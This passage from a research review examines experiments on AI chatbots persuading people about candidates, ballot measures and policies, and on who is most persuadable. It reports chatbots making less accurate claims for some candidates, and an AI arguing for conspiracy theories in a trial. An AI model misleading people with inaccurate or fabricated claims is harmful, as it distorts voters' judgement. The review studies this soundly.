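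| Candidate | Effect on supporters' likelihood of voting (points) | Plausible range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | +2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Trump | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Carney | +0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Poilievre | +1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
| Trzaskowski | +4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Nawrocki | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

Outside the United States, only Trzaskowski's supporters clearly became more likely to vote, and that effect disappeared when the AI was given less detailed instructions or told not to personalise its replies. The evidence that chatbots mobilise supporters is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they change opponents' preferences.

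Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. After talking to the pro-Harris AI, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and after talking to the pro-Trump AI, the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4. Neither increase differed significantly between Harris supporters and Trump supporters. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI changed the minds of some opponents and persuaded some lukewarm supporters to turn out. Those already planning to vote for Harris were counted as choosing her before the conversation, so any gain among her supporters had to come from people who leaned towards her but had planned to abstain or choose someone else.

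The margin of error on each comparison between the camps was nearly 2 percentage points, about as large as the effects, so the trial could have missed one camp moving twice as much as the other. The shifts were larger in Canada, at 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, but the difference between the camps was also too uncertain to interpret.

### A ballot measure with room to move

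The Massachusetts experiment handled the limits of the scale better, because everyone who heard a political argument had plenty of room to move in the direction it favoured. In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people rated their support for Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. People who began below 20 talked to an AI that argued either for a yes vote or that cats are better than dogs. People who began above 80 talked to an AI that argued either for a no vote or for cats. Those in the middle heard the case for yes or the case for no.

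| Initial support | People | Comparison | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 99 | Case for yes, against cats | +14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| 20 to 80 | 193 | Case for yes, against case for no | +22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Above 80 | 209 | Case for no, against cats | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The middle row again combines two opposing effects, perhaps 11 points each. These effects are far larger than those in the presidential race, probably because few people had thought much about psychedelics policy. Strong opponents moved 9 points further than strong supporters. That difference was barely significant by the usual threshold and not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers removed a sentence about what it might mean. The experiment therefore shows that people with extreme views on a little-discussed issue can be moved in either direction,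 but not whether one extreme is easier to move than the other.

### What happened when the AI couldn't use facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned some people to an AI instructed to persuade without facts or evidence. Its messages relied heavily on metaphor. One compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener.

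These AIs were much less persuasive. The gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because this comparison was randomised, it is stronger evidence than the American trial's finding that conversations containing more facts tended to change more minds.

However, the instructions forbade not only facts but also rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and "reason-based persuasion strategies". One referee called them "extremely lobotomizing". The AI made fewer attempts to answer likely objections and asked fewer questions that might make people reflect. The results show that much of the persuasive effect comes from reasoned argument, but not how much of that is due to facts in particular.

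If opponents are persuaded mainly by learning new facts, removing the facts should reduce persuasion most among them. In a related test, Lin and colleagues' regressions showed no detectable sign in either country that the loss of persuasiveness depended on which candidate people had preferred, though the estimates are imprecise.

In Poland, an AI that argued for Nawrocki without using facts appeared to backfire, as his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. Lin and colleagues write that the AI caused this shift, but the figure is only a before-and-after change, so regression to the mean may explain some or all of it.

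### Accuracy differed by candidate

Lin and colleagues used a Perplexity AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. In the American trial, the pro-Trump AI's messages scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris AI's. The gap narrowed from about 35 points in the opening message to about 9 in the last, mainly because the pro-Trump AI became more accurate.

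To test whether this was specific to one system, the researchers gave 12 other AI models the opening comments of 400 participants and rated the replies. Across these models, the arguments for Trump scored 49 points lower.

Vargiu and Nai describe claims for right-leaning candidates as substantially more inaccurate in all three countries. This description fits the United States better than Poland or Canada. Under the standard instructions, the pro-Nawrocki AI in Poland scored about 6 points lower on accuracy than its rival, and the pro-Poilievre AI in Canada scored only about 2 points lower. The Canadian gap grew to about 7 points when the AI was told to avoid facts.

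Lin and colleagues tested the fairness of the ratings in two ways. They first had the Perplexity model rate 207 online articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. The model's scores correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 among the fact-checkers. They then showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the model's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with all 80 verdicts.

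These checks make a simple partisan bias in the ratings less likely, but they have limits. News articles differ from campaign arguments, and the crowd saw each verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. A combined average can also hide disagreement between the parties. Low scores do not always mean that a message contained false statements, because messages sometimes lost points for one-sidedness instead of error. A message praising Harris's honesty and transparency scored 0, partly for being subjective, and so did one praising Trump's integrity.

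Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, attributes the chatbots' influence to a large amount of information, some of it invented. Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how far it moved people, and the less accurate pro-Trump AI was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the pro-Harris one. They did not randomly vary accuracy, so these trials cannot show whether false claims help persuade people. The accuracy gap is a difference in what people heard, so it would matter to voters even if Democrats and Republicans were equally easy to persuade.

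### Trials on policies and beliefs

Elections combine a candidate, a party and a set of policies, which single-issue trials can partly separate. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, on immigration and on schooling, in which the AI argued against each person's existing position. It moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points and increased support for candidates who shared the views it argued for. However, an AI that used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for change, had no clear effect on immigration attitudes.

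Every participant in this design hears an argument they oppose, so it provides good evidence that people can be moved at least slightly from their positions on issues that divide the parties. But it does not compare opponents with supporters, and an average over people pushed in opposite directions could hide a larger shift on one side.

In Walter's experiments, chatbots designed to reduce hostility between liberals and conservatives were equally effective for both groups. Hostility is a better measure than candidate choice for comparing the parties, because both sides can be given much the same message, that their opponents are less extreme or ill-intentioned than they may think.

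Hopkins and colleagues have studied dialogues about election denial, which have the opposite problem. In the United States, far more Republicans than Democrats believe that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. A trial aimed at correcting this belief can test whether an AI persuades Republicans on a subject close to their party identity, but not whether they are easier or harder to persuade than Democrats, because few Democrats hold the belief. Comparing the result with a trial on a false belief common among Democrats would not separate the effect of party from the effect of the claim.

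### Room to move

Opponents may move more because they start further from full support. If an argument moves everyone a tenth of the way to full support on a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 10 will move 9 points and someone who starts at 90 will move 1, although the argument was equally effective for both in proportional terms.

Some of the evidence fits well with a rule that people's opinions shift in proportion to how much room they have to move. Vargiu and Nai report that in a separate set of trials, on 707 policy issues, the most persuasive AI shifted opinion by 16 points on average and by 26 points, about 1.6 times as much, among people who had initially disagreed. If the average participant started at 50 on a 100-point scale and those who disagreed started at 25, those who disagreed had 1.5 times as much room to move. These starting points are assumed, but they show that the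 larger shift among opponents needn't mean that opponents are more open-minded.

As referees, Vargiu and Nai proposed a partial test for the American trial, leaving out supporters who had started at the very end of the scale. Lin and colleagues instead reported opponents and supporters separately. This prevents the scale's limit from lowering the estimate for opponents, but the limit still distorts a comparison of the two groups.

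The room people had to move on the scale can't fully explain the differences in persuasion. In Massachusetts, people at both extremes could have moved at least 80 points in the direction the AI argued, but the estimated effects were 14.8 points for one group and 5.6 for the other. Room to move also can't explain why Canadians and Poles moved so much more than Americans, unless the Canadians and Poles began much closer to the middle.

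### New information

Opponents of a candidate may move further than supporters because parts of the case for that candidate are new to them, while supporters have usually heard it many times. The sharp drop in persuasion when the AI did not use facts and reasoning is consistent with this explanation, as are the large effects on psychedelics policy and the small ones in a race involving Trump. In the Canadian and Polish trials, people who were more involved in politics also tended to move less.

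None of this directly tests whether the AI persuades people less when they already know its main facts. An experiment could do so by giving those facts to a random subset of participants a week before the conversation, but Lin and colleagues did not do this. Their participants also discussed the topic they cared about most. The researchers chose this because they thought it would increase persuasion, but later acknowledged that it might have reduced it, since people may already know most of what there is to say about that topic.

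### A wish to please the researcher

Participants might also guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers to be helpful. Opponents would have more room to do this than supporters, who had often given the most favourable answer possible before the conversation.

Lin and colleagues write that they told participants in the American trial that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They revealed the persuasive instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia (2025) instead reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which would be a serious concern. Even without being told, many participants must have noticed that the AI was taking sides, since it spent three messages praising one candidate.

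The trials without facts are the best evidence against the explanation that people changed their answers mainly out of politeness. An AI that compares Carney to a sea captain is as obviously in favour of him as one that cites his record, so politeness should have produced similar effects in both versions. But the version without facts had less than half the effect of the version with facts in Canada, and less than a quarter in Poland. A wish to please could still account for some of the effect that remained without facts.

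Lin and colleagues also contacted the American participants again, on average 41 days later, and 84% responded. About a third of the initial change in preference remained. A lasting change is harder to attribute to politeness, although some people may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent. The estimate also depends on comparing each person's early and late changes. Directly comparing the people assigned to the two AIs gave a gap of about the size this estimate implies, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

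All three explanations may be partly right. Many supporters began at the end of the scale and had no room to move further, which almost certainly accounts for some of the contrast with opponents. New information plausibly explains why opponents moved at all, and politeness probably contributes least.

### Is either American party easier to move?

In the American trial, Trump supporters seem at first to be easier to persuade. The gap between the two AIs was about 1.5 points larger among people one standard deviation to the Trump side of the average than among people equally far to the Harris side. The difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though the true figure could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 3 points.

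The difficulty is that the two camps were mostly responding to different arguments. Here is an invented example in which supporters are already at the end of the scale and can't move any further:

| | Shift after pro-Harris AI | Shift after pro-Trump AI | Gap between AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 4 points towards Harris | 0 | 4 |
| Harris supporters | 0 | 2 points towards Trump | 2 |

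These numbers would arise if Trump supporters were twice as easy to persuade and the two AIs made equally good cases, or if both camps were equally persuadable and the AI's case for Harris was twice as good. The second explanation is plausible because the AIs' arguments differed in accuracy and perhaps in other ways that nobody measured. Voters may also have had more left to learn about Harris than about Trump, since she had become the Democratic candidate only that summer.

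In the Canadian and Polish elections, the gap was somewhat larger among people who preferred the right-leaning candidate, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In Poland, the pattern also differed between models. With OpenAI's GPT, the gap was larger among people who leaned towards Nawrocki, whereas with the Chinese model DeepSeek it was, if anything, slightly smaller. If right-leaning voters were consistently easier to persuade, changing the model should not have reversed the pattern, but with about 250 people per model, the reversal could be due to chance.

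Results from outside elections do not strengthen the case that one party is generally easier to persuade. Walter's trials found similar effects for liberals and conservatives, and in the experiments on campaign advertisements from 2016, the estimated effect was very slightly larger for Democrats than for Republicans. Any party difference could also change with people's opinion of the technology. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people warned of a chatbot's bias found it less persuasive. Such warnings might reach one party more than the other.

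On current evidence, neither American party is consistently easier for a chatbot to persuade. Differences of a point or two remain possible, but the existing trials are poorly designed to find them. A better test would use many issues on which Democrats and Republicans start from the same position, randomly assign people from both parties to hear the same argument, and include arguments for both sides. If a gap persisted across those issues, researchers could attribute it to the audience much more confidently than a gap found in a trial about Harris and Trump.

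## Chatbot experiments compared by age, education, knowledge and trust in AI

Neither American party is reliably easier for a chatbot to persuade, so the bigger differences may lie in traits that cut across party. Trust in AI has the best support so far. In Canada and the United States, people who trusted AI more before the conversation tended to be persuaded more. In Poland, older people were persuaded less, and in Britain, AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue. There is no clear evidence of differences by gender, ethnicity or education, but most trials were too small to detect a moderate difference.

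### How a causal forest looks for moderators

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates the persuasive effect for people with any given combination of traits. It searches many traits together, so it can find patterns that testing one trait at a time would miss, such as an effect that is small only among older people who distrust AI.

Suppose 2,000 residents take part in the invented rent-cap experiment. The researchers set 1,000 of them aside and use data from the other 1,000 to build the forest. The algorithm draws a random sample of these residents and tries many ways of splitting it into two groups. For each split, it estimates the argument's effect in both groups.

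| Possible split | Effect in first group | Effect in second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters / homeowners | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Under 65 / 65 and over | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| High trust in AI / low trust | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The algorithm keeps the split with the largest difference, which here is trust in AI. It then repeats the search within each of the two new groups. Age might matter a lot among people with low trust, with effects of 7 points for the young and 2 for the old, but not at all among people with high trust. The algorithm stops splitting when the groups become too small to give a useful estimate, and the result is called a tree.

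A single tree is unreliable because swapping a few people could change the first split and everything below it. The forest therefore averages the estimates from hundreds or thousands of trees, each built from a different random sample of people and traits. Most versions also use data from some people to choose the splits and data from others to estimate the effects. Otherwise, a split chosen because of a chance result would make the difference between the groups look too large.

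The forest then predicts the argument's effect on each of the 1,000 people the researchers set aside, using only that person's traits. To check the predictions, the researchers can split these people into a half with high predicted effects and a half with low ones, then measure the argument's actual effect in each. An effect of 11 points in the high half and 5 in the low half would suggest that the predictions reflect a real pattern. If both effects were about 8 points, the predictions were probably based on chance patterns in the first sample.

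### Trust in AI and age

Lin and colleagues used causal forests to explore their Canadian and Polish election trials after the fact. The Canadian forest covered the 766 people whose AI had the standard instructions. It used 19 traits measured before the conversation, including age, income, education, gender, ethnicity, belief in God, political interest and everyday use of AI. The Polish forest used almost the same traits but left out ethnicity. To see how the effect varied with one trait, the researchers held the others at their medians and used people they had kept out of the training data.

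In Canada, the most important trait was trust in AI. The gap between the pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre AIs was larger among people who generally trusted AI more. In Poland, the most important trait was age, and the gap between the two AIs was smaller among older people.

The importance score counts how often the trees split on a trait, giving more weight to earlier splits. Some trait has to rank first even if none matters. The trees can split on age at dozens of points but on gender at only one or two, so a low rank for gender would be weak evidence that men and women respond alike.

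The two countries' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. If younger people tend to trust AI more, the trees can find nearly the same groups by splitting on age or trust, and chance differences in the sample can decide which comes first. There is some evidence of this overlap in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), which found that American adults rated ChatGPT's answers about climate claims as more credible if they were younger or already familiar with ChatGPT, though it measured credibility and not persuasion. The countries may also really differ, since the candidates, languages and samples were different. Researchers could test this by training a forest on the Canadian data and checking whether it predicts which Poles are persuaded most. Until someone does this, the rankings are best treated as suggestions for what to test next.

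The same two traits had come up in an earlier experiment on a different subject. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A randomly chosen 60% then spent about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. The rest discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. On a 0 to 100 scale, the argument reduced belief by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. The effect in the first study had not faded two months later.

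Costello and colleagues tested 11 traits together in one regression: age, race, gender, education, political orientation, political extremism, religiosity, trust in institutions, and familiarity with, use of and trust in generative AI. Only the two kinds of trust were consistently related to the size of the effect, which was larger among people with more trust. The researchers then ran causal forests. In the first study, age ranked first and trust in AI second. In the second study, trust in institutions ranked first, followed by trust in AI and then age. (The first study had not measured trust in institutions.)

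Age mattered in the forests but not consistently in the regression. This may be because the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, which would miss an effect that changes only after age 60, for example. Or the trees may simply have had more places to split on age.

The effect was smaller, but still present, among people with minimal trust in AI. The forest's estimates for them ranged from about 7 to 14 points, with a median of 10, compared with about 7 to 21 points across all the groups it examined.

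In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The first study's sample fell from 774 people to 748, and the average reduction in belief was still about 20%. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The group comparisons above come from the original analysis. They are more fragile than the average effect because adding or removing a few dozen people can change a subgroup's result much more.

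Later trials have mostly tested when the debunking works, and much less for whom. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which had 789 participants, the debunking lowered belief in theories that spread in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. It also still worked under most of the changes to the conversation that *Just the facts* tested on 1,297 people.

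It is still unclear whether trusting AI makes people easier to persuade. Costello and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, so their view of AI could have affected how they responded to its arguments. But *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the debunking also worked when people thought the AI was a human. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings about AI cut its persuasive effect by about 48% with no detectable fall in general trust in AI, so people can apparently become harder to persuade without trusting AI less.

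Researchers also need to measure trust before the conversation, because the conversation can change it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for it or against it. Those who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. If trust is measured only at the end, some of its link with persuasion could reflect persuasion affecting trust, rather than trust affecting persuasion. Lin and colleagues and the 2024 conspiracy study both measured trust beforehand.

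### Knowledge, prior opinion and AI's lead over people

The largest set of subgroup comparisons comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with human persuaders in four British experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In all, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten policy issues, and the AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to professionals, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

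| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply. An ordinary AI conversation contained about 37 checkable factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

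The researchers divided participants in 14 prespecified ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, into 49 overlapping subgroups. AI was statistically significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. The other four subgroups may have been too small to give a clear result.

AI's lead differed significantly by only two traits after correction for multiple tests: knowledge of the issue and prior opinion. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. It was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support for the policy and 3.7 among those at the 75th, though the second group had less room to increase its support.

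These figures describe AI's lead over people, which is a different thing from AI's own persuasive effect. The lead is AI's effect minus the human effect, so it can vary because of either one. All three rows of this invented table would produce the leads of 7.0 and 5.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found:

| | AI's effect, less informed | AI's effect, better informed | Human effect, less informed | Human effect, better informed |
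|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI moves the less informed more | 15 | 12 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| AI moves both equally | 14 | 14 | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| AI moves the better informed more | 13 | 15 | 6.0 | 9.6 |

AI's lead over human persuaders can be the same in two groups even when one group is much easier to persuade. If AI moved young people 18 points and old people 10, and human persuaders moved them 12 and 4, AI would lead by 6 points in both groups. The 45 subgroups are good evidence that AI beats human persuaders with nearly every kind of participant in the trial, but not that it persuades every kind equally.

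Still, less informed people may well be easier for AI to persuade, since more of its facts would be new to them. A direct test would compare AI persuasion with a neutral conversation, separately for less informed and better informed people.

There is more direct evidence on prior opinion, and its role depends on whether researchers measure attitudes or actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, in which AI encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand,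 while signing rose mostly among people who had. A further check suggested that supporters' attitudes did not move less just because their ratings were already near the top of the scale.

Knowledge may not affect action the way it seems to affect opinion. In the petition experiments, versions of the AI that taught participants more, according to the participants, changed attitudes more but did not produce more signatures. A group that looks hard to persuade in an opinion survey could therefore be the easiest to mobilise.

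In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the contests between AI and human persuaders. Between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The follow-up was not part of the original plan and is much too imprecise to compare groups. By a rough calculation from the range for AI, its effect would have to differ by about 4 points between two equal halves of the sample, about twice the remaining effect, for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

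### Experience with AI and trust in science

People who use AI often might be easier to persuade because they are comfortable with it, or harder because they have seen it make mistakes. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in China, where many people are wary of genetically modified food. They had 813 people discuss the subject with a chatbot built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The average attitude to the food rose from 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale.

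People who reported more experience with AI gained less, as did people with more trust in science. People who said they knew more about how AI works gained more, but only among the 556 participants who began with negative views of the food's risks. According to the paper's abstract, trust in science reduced persuasion in this sceptical group, but the regression results show no significant relationship there and a significant reduction among people who were already favourable.

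The experiment had no group that talked about something else, so all of these figures are before-and-after changes, and regression to the mean could explain them. For each trait, the people who started higher gained less:

| One extra point on a seven-point scale of | Attitude at the start | Gain after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with AI (everyone) | 0.50 higher | 0.25 smaller |
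| Trust in science (everyone) | 0.30 higher | 0.21 smaller |
| Knowledge of AI (sceptics) | 0.52 lower | 0.17 larger |

A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern, as Xi and colleagues suggest for trust in science. For the result on experience, they suggest that frequent users have learned to be wary of AI's errors. That explanation is reasonable, but testing it requires a trial with a control group. The 2024 conspiracy study had a control group, and it found that neither familiarity with generative AI nor use of it consistently changed the effect.

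That study also found that people who trusted institutions changed their views more, whereas in China people who trusted science changed theirs less. Trust in institutions and trust in science are different things, and only the American result comes from a randomised comparison, so it deserves more weight.

### Gender, ethnicity, education and personality

In the 2024 conspiracy study, the effect did not differ consistently by gender, race or education, but the study could easily have missed such differences. Judging from the uncertainty in its average effects, each of its two experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between men and women only if that difference was about 7 or 8 points, roughly half the size of the average effect. For an ethnic group that made up a tenth of the sample, the difference would have had to be 11 to 14 points. The study would therefore probably not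 have shown a difference even if the AI had persuaded such a group only half as well as everyone else.

There is even less evidence on personality. The closest measure in Costello and colleagues' study was how strongly people believed 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which reflects a general tendency towards such beliefs. This tendency made no statistically significant difference to the AI's effect. Among the most conspiratorial tenth of participants, the AI still reduced belief by 9 points (plausible range 3 to 15). The effect did vary with how much a particular theory mattered to someone's view of the world, and was about 6 points among people who gave it the highest importance. Attachment to a particular belief may therefore predict resistance better than a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

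The table brings together the main results. "Planned" means that the researchers had decided on the comparison before seeing the data.

| Trait | Study | Direction | Size | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Lin and colleagues, Canada | More trust, larger effect | Ranked first of 19 traits | No |
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues, conspiracies | More trust, larger effect | Median of 10 points even at minimal trust | Regression yes, forest no |
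| Trust in institutions | Costello and colleagues, conspiracies | More trust, larger effect | Ranked first in second study | Regression yes, forest no |
| Age | Lin and colleagues, Poland | Older, smaller effect | Ranked first of 18 traits | No |
| Gender, race, education | Costello and colleagues, conspiracies | No consistent difference | Could miss gaps of several points | Yes |
| Knowledge of the issue | Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | Less knowledge, larger AI lead | 7.0 against 5.4 points | Yes |
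| Prior opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against humans | Less initial support, larger AI lead | 8.7 against 3.7 points | Yes |
| Prior opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Attitudes: non-supporters moved more. Signing: supporters moved more | Not a single figure | No |
| Experience with AI | Xi and colleagues, China | More experience, smaller gain | 0.25 on a seven-point scale | Yes, but they expected the opposite |

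### Who joins an online panel

Nearly all of these participants came from paid online panels. Researchers can set quotas so that a sample matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity, as Costello and colleagues did in their first study. But quotas don't ensure that the older people who take part are typical of their age group. Suppose half of all people over 65 are comfortable with chatbots and would shift their views by 8 points, while the other half are not and would shift by 2. The true average is 5 points. If a panel recruits only the comfortable half, researchers will measure a shift of 8 points, and may conclude that age makes no difference if younger people also shift by about 8.

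The same problem affects comparisons by trust in AI. People who strongly distrust AI are probably less likely to volunteer for a chatbot study, so the trials may include few of the people whose responses would differ most.

Screening narrows the samples further. Costello and colleagues excluded people whose writing was not clear enough, because participants had to type out their beliefs and reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues required fluent English and used an AI model to screen out people who did not engage with the task. These rules improve the data but also remove some of the people with the least education or the weakest reading and writing. To test whether attention mattered, Costello and colleagues repeated their experiment with a panel known for less attentive participants. The effect was still large, at 11 points, compared with 12 and 17 in the main studies.

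Education and age are especially hard to study in the Chinese trial because 94% of participants had attended college and only about 2%, roughly 16 people, were over 55. Most participants (87%) also lived in cities. Older participants had somewhat less favourable attitudes to genetically modified food overall, but Xi and colleagues did not test whether these participants changed their minds less.

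The Polish and Chinese trials extend the evidence beyond English-speaking countries, but neither can represent countries where many people use AI only by voice, share a phone or read in a second language. The conspiracy, Chinese and British studies recruited only adults. Inferring adolescents' responses from the Polish result on age would be risky, because a trend among adults may not continue below 18.

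## Experiments that change what people believe about the source

People who trust AI more tend to change their views more when it argues with them, but this doesn't show that trust is the reason. To test this, researchers have randomly varied what they tell people about the same AI beforehand. An "AI-generated" label usually makes little difference. Telling people that the AI is biased against their party, or that it may be trying to persuade them, has reduced its persuasive effect by a quarter to a half.

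### Do credible sources persuade more?

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students articles on four subjects, including whether atomic-powered submarines were feasible. They told some students that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others that the same text came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, the net share of students who had moved towards an article's conclusion was about 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones.

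Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The trusted articles had lost some of their influence and the distrusted ones had gained some, perhaps because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later researchers often failed to reproduce this delayed gain, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

In a 2004 review of five decades of experiments, Chanthika Pornpitakpan concluded that credible sources usually persuade more, but that credibility can make a source less persuasive under some conditions. The effect of credibility depends on the message and the audience, among other things, so it is hard to predict from the older research how much doubts about an AI would change its persuasiveness.

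Changing the source of a message can also raise trust more than it raises support for what the message proposes. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, in which the messenger belonged to either the participant's own party or the other one. On scales from 0 to 10, a messenger from the same party raised trust by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats. Support for the technology rose by 0.37 and 0.41 points, about a third as much.

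### When a party leader contradicts the argument

A party leader's opinion could move supporters directly, or it could make them less receptive to arguments for the other side. Suppose an argument for a rent cap raises support by 5 points, and hearing that their party's leader opposes the cap lowers it by 8. If the two effects add up, people who get both will end up 3 points lower than people who get neither. The argument has still worked, because without it they would have been 8 points lower. If loyalty made people less receptive, the argument would add less than 5 points once they knew the leader's view.

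Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether messages still persuade American partisans when their party's leader disagrees, using 48 messages on 24 policy issues. They randomly varied whether participants read a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions influenced opinion, often more than the messages did, but did not noticeably reduce the messages' effect. Rand writes in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people treated the leader's position and the message's argument as two separate pieces of evidence, and that this held across demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and reached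 the same result.

The leaders in this experiment stated a position without defending it. Real leaders, and the media that support them, also supply counterarguments and attack their opponents. Jin Woo Kim's 2025 experiment on American health care reform came closer to those conditions by first strengthening people's party identity and then presenting the information uncivilly. The information moved opinion by 3 percentage points instead of 6.

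The source of a political message sometimes affects people more than its content. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger*, played people speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared their effects with those of an actor reading the same words. The leaders had more influence than the actor only when they told their own party something it didn't expect from them. *Endorsements vs. information* found that during the pandemic, endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement widened the differences between groups. Nonpartisan information rarely did so.

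A speaker's party can produce uneven effects even when the arguments alone do not. A chatbot has no party unless someone gives it one or convinces people it has one.

### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a random third that an expert AI model had written it, another third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more, so the label could have cut the effect by up to about 18%.

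Participants noticed the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author. The messages may have persuaded people through their content alone. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people held firm views on, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference.

Older people may have reacted differently. Their support rose 3.1 points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert, and this remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But Gallegos and colleagues describe their overall findings as robust across age, and a significant effect among older people doesn't establish that younger people reacted less. The result for older people also compares an AI label with a human expert label, whereas the effect of a rule requiring AI labels would depend on how labelled AI text compares with unlabelled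 text.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a trial in which labels did not clearly reduce a chatbot's influence on people's opinions in conversation either. In the trial, 1,500 people in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it.

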